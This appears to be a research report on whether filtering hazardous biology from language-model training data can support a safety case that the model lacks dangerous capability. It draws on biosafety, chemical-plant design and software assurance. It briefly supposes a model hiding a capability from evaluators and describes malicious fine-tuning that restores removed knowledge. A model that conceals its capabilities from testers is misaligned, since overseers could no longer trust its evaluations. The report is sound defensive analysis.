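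Better biological containment allowed researchers to use somewhat weaker physical containment. For most experiments with primate DNA, they could use EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory or EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory. The guidelines always called for both kinds of containment, so that either could make up for a failure of the other. They also ruled out some experiments, including any that put the gene for botulinum toxin into a new organism. Singer accepts that the strictest containment might have been enough for these experiments, but says the possible danger if it failed was too great.

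It is unclear how much weakening the bacteria improved safety. Talbot's retrospective, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, still described the risks of the research as hypothetical. If ordinary K12 carrying foreign genes would also have been harmless, the absence of a disaster is little evidence that weakened strains were necessary. The case is more useful as an example of how to set a standard of proof than as evidence that the standard prevented harm.

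### Problems with removing hazards

Removing a hazard from one place can create or increase one somewhere else. A plant that stores less chlorine may need more deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto the roads. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants and were much safer for anyone near a leaking refrigerator, but scientists later found that these chemicals damaged the ozone layer.

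The term "inherently safer" compares one design with another for a particular hazard, but people may read it as "safe". Diluted ammonia still harms anyone it splashes, and a plant that has dealt with its toxic gas may still catch fire. A company that uses the term without naming the hazard may give the impression that its plant needs less protection of every kind.

Rules about design choices are also hard to write. A regulator can inspect a relief valve, but to decide whether a company should have used a different chemical process, the regulator has to understand the alternatives, their costs and the new risks they bring. The company usually knows far more about these than the regulator does.

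In 2024 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required many refineries and chemical plants to carry out a safer technology and alternatives analysis. This means examining an existing process for opportunities to use inherently safer technology or design, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). In February 2026, EPA proposed in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) to drop the requirement for existing facilities. The analysis would remain only for certain new processes, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA's Proposal to Change Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule*. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that the public comment period has closed, and it expects a final rule later in 2026.

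Holland & Knight (2026) report EPA's main evidence, which is that reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule existed. This suggests that the older rules, or other changes in the industry, were reducing accidents, but it doesn't show how many more accidents safer designs would have prevented. The number of accidents is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, which inherently safer design is meant to prevent, because a leak that injures one worker and an explosion that destroys a town each count as one accident.

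Better evidence may not be available for some time. Many of the 2024 rule's deadlines had not yet arrived when EPA published the proposal (Sidley, 2026), so few plants can have tried the disputed requirements for long. Each new version of the rules since 2017 has also led to lawsuits. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) reports that the challenge to the 2024 version is on hold while EPA writes the next one.

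### Does data filtering remove a hazard?

Kush Varshney applied inherently safe design to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He proposed using interpretable models and excluding inputs that aren't causally related to the predicted outcome. Data filtering also leaves something out, but Varshney's aim was to stop models from relying on misleading patterns. A model that scores loan applications can't use an excluded input unless someone redesigns the model, whereas a language model trained without virology can still read a virology paper that a user pastes in.

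The main reason to doubt that filtering training data is elimination is that it removes stored knowledge but leaves the model's general ability to read, reason and explain. A chemical plant that holds no toxic gas is in a similar position if it still has the equipment to make the gas and anyone can deliver the ingredients. Filtering does share the quality that puts elimination at the top of the hierarchy of controls, since after training it doesn't depend on a device working or a person acting.

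Elimination would mean building a model that could not use dangerous knowledge even if someone supplied it. GPT-2's inability to process audio is an example. To do the same for virology, the developer might have to give up the model's general scientific reasoning, which is much of why it is useful.

Minimisation is not an exact match either, because the amount of data removed is a poor measure of the hazard removed. If a plant halves its stock of chlorine, the largest possible leak is half as big. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half for its gpt-oss models, but this does not show that the models were half as dangerous. A hundred copies of one paper may teach a model little more than a single copy does, and one paper left in the data may contain the step that an attacker needs. The model may also work out some of what was removed.

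Moderation may be the closest of Kletz's four strategies to filtering a model's training data. Diluted ammonia is much less dangerous than pure ammonia in an ordinary accident, but someone with the right equipment could concentrate it again. A filtered model is likewise less dangerous in ordinary use, and restoring the missing knowledge takes data, computing and skill. Unlike a plant operator, who has no reason to concentrate ammonia that the company has just diluted, an attacker may want the missing knowledge very much. Most guidance on inherently safer design is about accidents, so it has no equivalent of the retraining budget that a claim about a filtered model needs.

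Filtering can also move a hazard. If a developer kept the sensitive papers in a database for trusted researchers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggested, losing the model's weights would be less dangerous, but the developer would have to guard the database. This may well be a good trade, since it is easier to withdraw access to a database than to recall published weights, but the safety case should cover both the model and the database.

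The IAEA's test is stricter, because a proof of impossibility can't rely on active components or operators. Software that blocks a filtered model's searches is an active component (an engineering control in the hierarchy of controls), and staff who screen customers' fine-tuning data are operators (their screening is an administrative control). Almost every claim about a filtered general-purpose model would therefore have to meet the IAEA's other standard, which requires high confidence that the harm is extremely unlikely. A low test score would not meet that standard without an explanation, supported by experiments, of why the model is incapable.

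The weakened bacteria are a better comparison in other respects. Their designers also tried to make a useful organism unable to do one thing, and knew that the ability might return. A strain that can't make a nutrient can still live anywhere that supplies it, so this weakness protects people only if the nutrient is rare outside the laboratory. Filtering a model's training data likewise protects people only if the model can't easily get the missing information elsewhere, and published virology papers are easy to find. The bacteria could also regain abilities by picking up DNA from other organisms, much as a model can through retraining. NIH recommended that people taking antibiotics, or with certain digestive conditions, stay away from the work for a time, because K12 bacteria might behave differently in their bodies.

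NIH required evidence beyond the design of the bacteria. It set a numerical limit on escaped bacteria, required tests of the finished combination of strain and carrier DNA, and left the decision to someone outside the laboratory that built it. Developers of filtered models have no agreed limit, and the one for bacteria wouldn't directly apply, because people can copy and share a single successful answer from a model.

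The two stages of testing would be easier to copy. In a rough equivalent of EK2, an outside team would question a filtered model, retrain it within a stated budget and supply it with documents, all under controlled conditions. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss came close to this, although OpenAI's own researchers did the retraining. The equivalent of EK3 would be the realistic trial proposed earlier, in which novices work with either the filtered model or an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for a filtered language model.

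## What evidence about the process is needed?

A developer that claims designed inability needs detailed records, because a reviewer who has only the finished model can't see what the developer left out of its training data. NIH required similarly detailed records for weakened bacteria. The table lists the records a developer needs, in the order of the development steps they cover.

| Record | Failure it guards against | Inadequate evidence | Adequate evidence |
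|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer turned the hazard into a list of material to exclude | The filter works as intended but removes the wrong material | "We removed dangerous biology" | A specialist analysis linking each step of an attack to the knowledge it takes, with reasons for anything the developer kept |
| The filter's specification and error rates | The filter misses more than the developer thinks | A high score on documents resembling those used to build the filter | The exact version and settings, with miss rates for each topic, language and type of document in the real data |
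| Coverage of every stage | The material returns in mid-training, synthetic data or reinforcement learning | "We filtered the pretraining data" | A list of every dataset and practice task, with the results of checking each one |
| The link between the filtered data and the released weights | The developer releases a model from another training run, or one built on unfiltered weights | A description of the planned training run | Logs that connect the data to each saved copy of the model, which an outsider has checked |
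| A comparison with an unfiltered model | The model fails its tests for some other reason | A comparison with the developer's previous model | An unfiltered twin, or pairs of smaller models at several sizes |
| Control of later changes | An update restores the ability | A promise to retest after "major" updates | A log of every change, and a written rule for which changes reopen the claim |

### Deciding what to exclude

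To filter out whatever would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has to specify documents, passages or terms that software can recognise. It will usually keep some risky material on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum points out that data on pathogens can help a model assist with vaccine development as well as with making a pathogen more dangerous. If the developer records what it kept and why, a reviewer who later finds hazardous knowledge in the model can tell whether the filter failed or the developer accepted the risk.

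In *Deep Ignorance*, a language model checked that each term on the list, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in hazardous papers. The paper also prints a random sample of 100 terms, which shows readers how broad the list is. The sample includes both "filoviruses" (the family that Ebola belongs to) and "bioinformatics".

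They used the WMDP questions as their target and did not try to settle which knowledge a model should be allowed to have. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a safety case the developer would also have to show that an attacker needs the excluded material, which is the first of the designed argument's six premises.

A developer that leaves out training for a skill also needs to define that training. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, for example, but an exercise in fixing memory errors is ordinary programming practice that also teaches something about exploiting them. Unless the developer specifies which exercises it counted as cyber tasks, outsiders have to guess what it left out. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributed the model's weakness in both biological threats and cyberattacks partly to avoiding relevant training, but Anthropic gives that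 explanation only for cyber in the executive summary of its system card.

### Measuring what the filter misses

A filter can mistakenly discard harmless documents or keep hazardous ones. For an inability claim, the second error matters more and is much harder to measure.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but that figure is weak evidence that it catches hazardous web pages. Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in the set, 2,444 were scientific papers and 7,338 were versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The other 1,027 were web pages, which the researchers had chosen from pages already flagged by the filter's list of terms, so the list could hardly miss them. The list caught 98.02% of the hazardous documents without the web pages and 98.21% with them, the increase one would expect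 if it caught all 1,027.

The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and rewritten papers. It doesn't show how often the list misses a web page that discusses the same subject in everyday words. The researchers warn that almost all their labelled examples were scientific papers, which is why they added the rewritten versions and the web pages.

Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their hazardous test documents were a language model's answers to WMDP questions, and the questions used to test the finished models also came from WMDP. The researchers also read samples of real documents that their filter had flagged and found the flags correct. This is evidence that the filter wasn't discarding much harmless text, but it can't show what hazardous text the filter missed.

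To find hazardous documents that the filter missed, someone has to read what it kept. Random sampling is slow because hazardous documents are rare. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept about 375 million web documents. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10,000 of them were hazardous, experts would have to read about 112,000 chosen at random and find none. Reading the documents most likely to be mistakes is more efficient, such as those that scored just below the filter's threshold or are in a language it handles poorly. The developer can also add known hazardous documents of many types to the data and count how many get past the filter.

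The developer has to record the filter's settings as well as its design, because a statement that the developer "used a classifier" doesn't show how much data was removed. *Deep Ignorance* used a two-step filter that removed 4.96% of the higher-quality documents at the chosen threshold, but only 2.02% at a higher one.

### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer's training data contains one million hazardous documents and its filter catches 99% of them. The number left is

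1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10,000.

Ten thousand documents is about 40% of the 24,453 hazardous papers that *Deep Ignorance* used to try to restore the missing knowledge. This comparison doesn't show whether 10,000 documents are enough to give a model the ability, because *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on those papers alone and went through them twice. In an ordinary training run, the 10,000 documents would be scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and a model would probably learn less from them.

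A filter's effect also depends on which documents it misses. Suppose the million documents cover 100 topics, with 10,000 on each. One filter misses 1% of the documents on every topic, leaving 100 on each. Another catches everything on 99 topics and misses the last topic completely. Both filters catch 99% of the documents, but a model trained with the second could perform as well on the missed topic as a model trained on unfiltered data. If that topic covers the step where most attackers get stuck, the second filter provides little protection.

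The figure of one million is an estimate, because a developer can count the hazardous documents it removed but has to work out the total from the filter's catch rate. Suppose it removed 990,000 hazardous documents. If the filter catches 99%, there were one million to begin with and 10,000 remain. If it catches only 90%, there were 1.1 million and 110,000 remain, which is 11 times as many.

Even an exact count would not show what a model had learned from those documents or worked out without them. To interpret the count, the developer could train a series of smaller models with 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hazardous documents deliberately left in, then test each one. If scores stay near chance up to 100,000 documents, an estimate that 10,000 remain is reassuring, at least for models of that size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a similar experiment with deliberate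 labelling errors.

### Following the data to the released model

Developers often finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, in which they use more specialised text of higher quality. Scientific material tends to be most concentrated at this stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, a collection of academic papers made up 23% of the mid-training text. If the researchers had filtered only the earlier web text, they would have ended training with text rich in the material they were trying to exclude. They filtered both stages, and when they later gave two of the models extra practice with multiple-choice questions, they filtered the questions too.

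Commercial models go through more stages than this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes pretraining, then mid-training "to improve specific knowledge and capabilities", then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra's training data included synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and specialised internal and third-party models that OpenAI does not name. Some of the data is from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model's release. To claim designed inability for a model made this way, a developer would need to know what knowledge each generating model had and show that the late additions had gone through the filter.

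For reinforcement learning, the records should cover the practice tasks, the tools the model could use, and what it retrieved with them. If the model could search the web while it practised, it may have learned from papers the filter had removed.

All these records describe data, but users receive a set of weights, so the developer also has to show that those weights were trained on that data. A team might release the wrong saved copy by mistake, or save money by starting from an older model without realizing it had learned the hazardous material. The record of how the weights were produced should begin with a statement like OpenAI's that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model.

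The developer can support such a statement with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Hashes of the filtered data and of each saved copy of the model can show that nobody has swapped a file since the hashes were recorded, but not that the training run used the data. To test that, an outside team could train one saved copy on the recorded data for a short stretch and check that the result closely matches the next saved copy. *Deep Ignorance* released copies of its models from the end of the web-text stage as well as the finished versions, which makes part of such a check possible.

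Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is informative only if the two are otherwise alike, so a developer's previous model is a poor substitute for an unfiltered twin. Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Small twins are cheap by the industry's standards. The contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*, including the unfiltered model and several filtered ones, came to $476,000. A reasonable minimum is therefore to train pairs of smaller models at several sizes, even when a full-sized twin would be too expensive or dangerous.

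Someone also has to keep the records current after release. Lee and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so the version it is using may differ from the one it assessed. They propose a registry where overseers can store approved safety cases and trace changes between versions. For a filtered model, each entry could include the hash of the weights and a list of all data added since the last assessment.

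### What developers disclose

In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged whether it had worked.

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers, says AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Another likely reason is that their safety cases don't depend on filtering, so they have little reason to document it for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2025 that developers relied more heavily on safeguards applied after release, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

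The 2026 documents show little change. In April, xAI did not describe filtering hazardous material out of Grok 4.20's training data. The model answered 91% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 61% for the human baseline, so xAI could hardly have claimed that the model lacked this knowledge. xAI relied on refusal training and on filters that block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

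In July, Anthropic wrote that it had used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Claude Opus 5. In its description of the training data, Anthropic does not specify whether "classification" means finding weapons-related text or just spam. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, so its argument that the model is safe in those areas depends on safeguards and not on inability. Anthropic describes the pretraining data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, in similarly general terms, as "large, diverse datasets".

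In September, OpenAI described Astra's training text as "filtered for quality and safety". It had disclosed more about its filters for gpt-oss a year earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes some of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but that claim is about the model's behavior rather than gaps in its knowledge.

European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5. The form that OpenAI completed for Astra has sections on copyright and on removing illegal content, but none on removing dangerous knowledge, much of which is legal to publish. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the optional space for other information about data processing. Regulators could learn more about filtering by adding a few questions to this form.

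Developers may still be filtering, but outsiders have no basis for giving them credit for it. Developers also have a good reason to keep some details private, since a complete list of excluded terms might help an attacker decide what to look for. They could instead show the full specification to an independent reviewer and publish the error rates, perhaps with a sample of the terms.

### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

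Software engineers have disagreed for decades about how much the records of a careful process prove. The best-known example of the process approach is DO-178C, the 2011 guidance that aviation regulators use when they approve aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be. At Level A, where a failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and record-keeping. They must meet 26 at Level D, where a failure would have only a minor effect, and none at Level E.

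DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any level. An engineer who has met all 71 objectives can't conclude that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing can't establish such a rate either, which helps explain why the industry relies heavily on process.

John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York criticised this approach in *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?* (2001). They observed that safety standards prescribe different techniques for the most critical software, and that there is little evidence that the stricter requirements lead to fewer failures. They preferred to first identify how a particular system's software could contribute to an accident, then collect evidence about the software itself.

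Aviation's safety record offers some support for the process approach, since very few airliner accidents have come from software that departed from its requirements. But the record doesn't show which of the objectives are responsible, and requirements can themselves be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, as its requirements allowed. Similarly, a model's filter could remove every topic on its list when the list itself is wrong.

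Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects both kinds of evidence for computer-based systems that protect a reactor. It requires "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building measures". For production excellence, the developer must demonstrate good practice from the first specification to the installed system, including recognised standards, quality management and thorough testing. For the independent measures, people independent of the supplier must examine the finished software and assess the testing, even if the production record is good. If the record has a weakness, the regulator expects the developer to compensate with measures that address it.

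Independent checks on the reactor protection system at the Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, included comparing the contents of the memory chips with the program that reviewers had analysed. Checking that a model's released weights came from the filtered data guards against the same failure, which is that the system in use differs from the one the evidence describes.

The two-part requirement would suit filtered models well. The records in the table would be the evidence of production excellence. An outside team could provide the independent part by sampling the documents that the filter kept, repeating part of the training, and testing and retraining the released weights. The team should use its own list of hazardous topics, so that it doesn't miss the same ones the developer did.

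In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and check those lines. Process evidence for a language model is weaker in this important respect, because nobody can identify the weights that implement "no virology". The comparison with an unfiltered model and the retraining tests therefore have to provide the evidence that code inspection provides for a reactor's software.

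McDermid and Pumfrey's objection applies too, since nobody has shown which filtering practices reliably produce a lasting inability. It would be premature to create a "Level A" for data filtering and assume that any developer that met its objectives had made a safe model. But AI researchers can study which practices work more easily than aircraft engineers can. It would be very expensive to write the same flight-control software dozens of times, with and without a particular technique, and then wait for failures. AI researchers can train dozens of small models with different filters in a few weeks and test each one for the filtered knowledge.

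## How much confidence do the two kinds of evidence give together?

A reviewer may have good records of how a developer filtered its data, as well as a long run of dangerous tasks that the model failed. Neither proves that the model lacks the capability, and it isn't obvious how much confidence the two justify together. Engineers have studied the same question for software, because they often know something about both how a team wrote a program and how it did in tests. They say a safety case has two legs when it contains two separate lines of argument for one claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives a real example, the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor in the UK, where the nuclear regulator asks for both kinds of evidence.

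Two lines of argument are alternatives only if each supports the whole claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments from "complementary" ones, which each support part of the claim. If a developer filters virology out of the training data but tests the model only on chemistry, good chemistry results can't make up for virology material the filter missed. Filtering and testing can be alternatives only if they address the same capability.

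### Why two legs are better than one

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the legs of an argument are independent. If they were, two legs that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99%, because the argument would fail only if both legs did. Similarly, a nuclear plant with two channels that can each shut down the reactor loses protection only if both channels fail. But if engineers discovered that their tests didn't resemble real use, they would have reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the system in other ways too. Littlewood had already called claims of independence between the failures of different versions of a system "not believable" in *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (2000).

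Bloomfield and Littlewood separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the assumptions behind it. If protection software handles 4,603 demands in testing without a failure, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, assuming the tests represent real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. Longer testing reduces only the doubt about the evidence.

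In their worked examples, the first leg is a test that would give 90% confidence if its assumptions were true. There is a 10% chance that they are false, so this leg gives 81% confidence by itself. The table shows how much confidence a second leg adds if its assumptions also have a 10% chance of being false.

| Second leg | Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
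| None | Not applicable | 81% |
| Another test, whose assumptions fail whenever the first test's do | 10% | 81% |
| Another test, with related assumptions | 5% | 85.5% |
| Another test, with unrelated assumptions | 1% | 89.1% |
| A mathematical proof, with unrelated assumptions | 1% | 98.1% |

A second test can't raise confidence above 90% here, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound tests are no better than one. A proof does better because it would settle the claim if its assumptions were true. A data filter wouldn't settle the claim even if it removed everything on a correct list, because the model might work out the missing knowledge. Filtering would therefore add less than the last row suggests.

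### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright modelled a two-legged argument in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). One leg is a long test without failures. The other is verification, which checks that the program meets its specification. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle, the method for judging the test results. Someone who misunderstands what the system is for may get both wrong.

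A second line of evidence often helps. In one example, each line alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the lines were independent, would have given 1.4%. The benefit depends heavily on whether errors in the two lines occur together. In a version with a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, the final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle would still be right in that case, and 9.8% if it would be wrong too.

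But adding a second kind of evidence can also lower confidence. In another example, confidence in the claim starts at 80%. Verification alone raises it to 96.6% and testing alone to 99.96%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. An engineer who had already tested this system would become less confident on learning that it had also passed verification.

This happens because, in the example, a system has less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, which makes the clean test much less reassuring.

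An audit of a data filter could have the same effect. Suppose an auditor searches hundreds of millions of documents that passed the filter for virology and finds none. Real filters miss some documents, so the auditor may be searching for the wrong terms, perhaps because they came from the filter's list. If the evaluators also used that list to write their questions, the model's low score is weaker evidence of inability than it seemed before the audit.

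A long run of tests without a failure can by itself lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 such tests. With the numbers they chose, a system built to a correct specification would fail about seven times on average in that many tests, so a clean run suggests that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is missing failures. Similarly, if a language model fails thousands of tasks that even a weak model would sometimes pass, the evaluators should check how they mark the answers.

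Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce these effects, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. They also prove that a clean test can't lower confidence in a claim of perfection, because a perfect system never fails. Similarly, a model that completely lacks a capability fails every time, so further failures can't count against the claim that it completely lacks the capability, though they can count against a weaker claim, such as that the model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

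*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that a long enough run of tests without failures eventually lowers a cautious assessor's confidence if the outcomes may depend on one another and the other evidence is weak. The paper therefore advises assessors to have enough other evidence before they start testing. This matters for language models because the prompts in an evaluation are often variations on one another.

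### Fewer tests for the same confidence

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use evidence about process to estimate the probability that software has no faults. They see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a list of precautions, but the precautions are meant to avoid faults altogether and may succeed with simple products. Fault-free software never fails, however long it runs, so a 90% chance that a system has no faults gives at least 90% confidence that it will get through 10,000 demands. To get that confidence from testing instead, engineers could try to show that the system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000.

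They then add the test results. Let P be the probability that the software has no faults, and suppose that faulty software fails on each demand with probability q. After a demands without a failure, the probability of getting through b more is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(a+b)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^a).

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest answer. That value lies between the extremes, because software with a very high q would already have failed in testing, and software with a very low q would rarely fail in use.

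The reduction in testing can be large. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that a system will handle 3,000 more demands. They would first need to see 57,000 demands without a failure, according to the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for an observer with no prior opinion. Under the worst-case formula, the engineers would need about 15,000 if P is 50% and about 1,000 if P is 90%. The same reasoning applies to a filtered model if success at the dangerous task is counted as a failure.

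### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of evidence combine in an inability argument. Let t be the probability, judged from the design evidence before any testing, that the AI model lacks the capability. If it has the capability, assume that it succeeds on each trial with probability 1%, whatever happened on the others. After n failures in a row, the probability that it lacks the capability is

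t / (t + (1 − t) × 0.99^n).

If t is 0.5, evaluators need 458 failures in a row to reach 99% confidence. If better design evidence raises t to 0.9, they need 239. (The earlier bound of roughly 3/n answers a different question, since it limits the success rate without using any evidence about design.)

This calculation assumes that enough trials would reveal the capability. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the tests would miss it however many trials the evaluators ran, perhaps because the model was hiding it or because the proxy tasks measured something else. The formula becomes

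t / (t + (1 − t) × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99^n)).

As n grows, 0.99^n shrinks towards zero but the 0.1 remains, so confidence can never exceed about 90.9% if t is 0.5, or 98.9% if t is 0.9. At t = 0.5, the first 458 trials already give 90.2%, and a million more would add less than one percentage point.

More trials of the same kind can't raise this ceiling, because repeating tests that can't detect the capability won't reveal it. Better design evidence raises the ceiling by increasing t, and better tests can raise it by making a miss less likely. If stronger elicitation cut the chance of a miss from 10% to 1%, the ceiling at t = 0.5 would rise to 99%.

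### When the filter and the tests share a mistake

The calculation is also valid only if the tests' chance of missing the capability doesn't depend on whether the filter worked. Suppose the developer uses the same list of hazards to build the filter and write the tests, and there is a 5% chance that the list omits the route an attacker would take. The filter and the tests would then both miss that route. If a cautious reviewer assumes that the model would have the capability in that case, even perfect filtering and testing of everything on the list can't justify more than 95% confidence that the model lacks it.

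With imperfect filtering and tests, the ceiling is lower still. If t and the 10% chance of a miss apply only when the list is complete, the ceiling falls from 98.9% to 93.5% at t = 0.9, and from 90.9% to 83.0% at t = 0.5. The clean results also make the list more doubtful, because they are certain only if it is incomplete. At t = 0.5, the probability that the list is incomplete rises from 5% to 8.7%. This is a milder form of the effect that Littlewood and Wright found.

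If the filter and the tests used separate lists, each with an independent 5% chance of leaving out the route, the ceiling at t = 0.9 would rise from 93.5% to about 97.6%.

### Making the legs more independent

The most direct remedy is for two teams to draw up the lists without consulting each other and to start from different material. The developer's team could search the scientific literature for dangerous papers, while an outside team could work through an attacker's plan to find where a novice would get stuck.

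Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both teams missed. Suppose each team lists 50 routes, and 45 appear on both lists. The second team found 90% of the first team's routes, so if the teams worked independently, its 50 routes are probably about 90% of all routes. The total would then be about 56, and the two lists together contain 55, so about one is missing. If only 25 routes appeared on both lists, about 25 would be missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. For hazards, the estimate will probably be too low, because experts tend to think of the same well-known attacks.

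The filter and the tests should also use different sources and tools. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter and the test questions drew on the same papers. If the same language model labels documents for the filter and writes the test questions, it could miss the same topic both times. An outside red team that is free to choose its own approach may find a route to the capability that neither the filter nor the tests cover.

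Bloomfield and Littlewood consider going further, by choosing legs whose assumptions are less likely to fail together than if they failed independently. They warn that this would probably have a drawback. To avoid shared weaknesses, each leg might have to rest on weaker assumptions, and it would then need more evidence to support the same claim.

A formula from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, shows why varied evidence is worth more. If reviewers already have evidence E₁ for a claim C, new evidence E₂ multiplies their confidence by

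P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The top of the fraction is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is its overall probability. A model that has failed 1,000 prompts will probably fail 1,000 similar ones whether or not it has the capability, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reviewers learn little. They learn more from a retraining test in which the model is slow to learn the missing subject, because that result is less likely if the model is hiding its knowledge.

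### Can anyone justify these numbers?

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but still object that nobody knows whether t is 0.5 or 0.9. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give this objection considerable support. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to a fragment of the cyberattack template from Goemans and colleagues. Although the fragment had only seven components, they found that they would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They expect this to be very hard, particularly for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would take a dangerous model offline within a day.

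Many practitioners are sceptical of quantified confidence too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that the proposed methods for quantifying confidence can give implausible results, and that proponents usually illustrate these methods with examples instead of testing them.

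Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to make such probabilities more reproducible by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The method estimated a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks, and the estimate varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the method was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. But nobody has a set of safety cases with known answers for testing the method, and 50 copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

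The calculation behind the 99.3% figure treats every component as necessary, so adding another uncertain claim can only lower the overall confidence. A second leg is another way to support the same conclusion, so the figure doesn't count directly against two-legged arguments. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open how much a second leg could help, and propose a special type of step for combining evidence that relies on sufficiently different mechanisms.

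Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper assessment of risk requires a quantitative assessment of confidence. A developer that releases a model is acting on some level of confidence, even if it never states that level as a number.

Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case method makes this easier, because it requires only the probability that a system has no faults, not an estimate of how often a faulty one would fail. Someone still has to estimate that probability, and they point out that people tend to judge probabilities well only when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on data filtering have had very little feedback of this kind.

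Experiments could provide some evidence of how reliably designed inability works. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed an experimental check on whether confidence that software is fault-free leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. For data filtering, researchers could train small models with filters for different subjects, try hard to elicit the filtered capability from each model, and count how many still had it. If 29 out of 29 models lacked it, the researchers could be 95% confident that such filters work at least 90% of the time on models of that size. The filters and subjects would need to vary, because 29 runs of one filter on one subject would be closer to a single experiment.

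The 1% success rate in the worked model is no easier to justify than t. If the true rate were 0.1%, 458 failures at t = 0.5 would justify only 61% confidence instead of 99%. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, studied the equivalent quantity for software, the probability that a program will fail under test if it contains a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo say that engineers usually can't establish a minimum rate, because it is hard to show by experiment that a rare event never happens. An unfiltered twin would show how often a model with the full capability succeeds, but a filtered model that had learned a little from the documents its filter missed might succeed less often.

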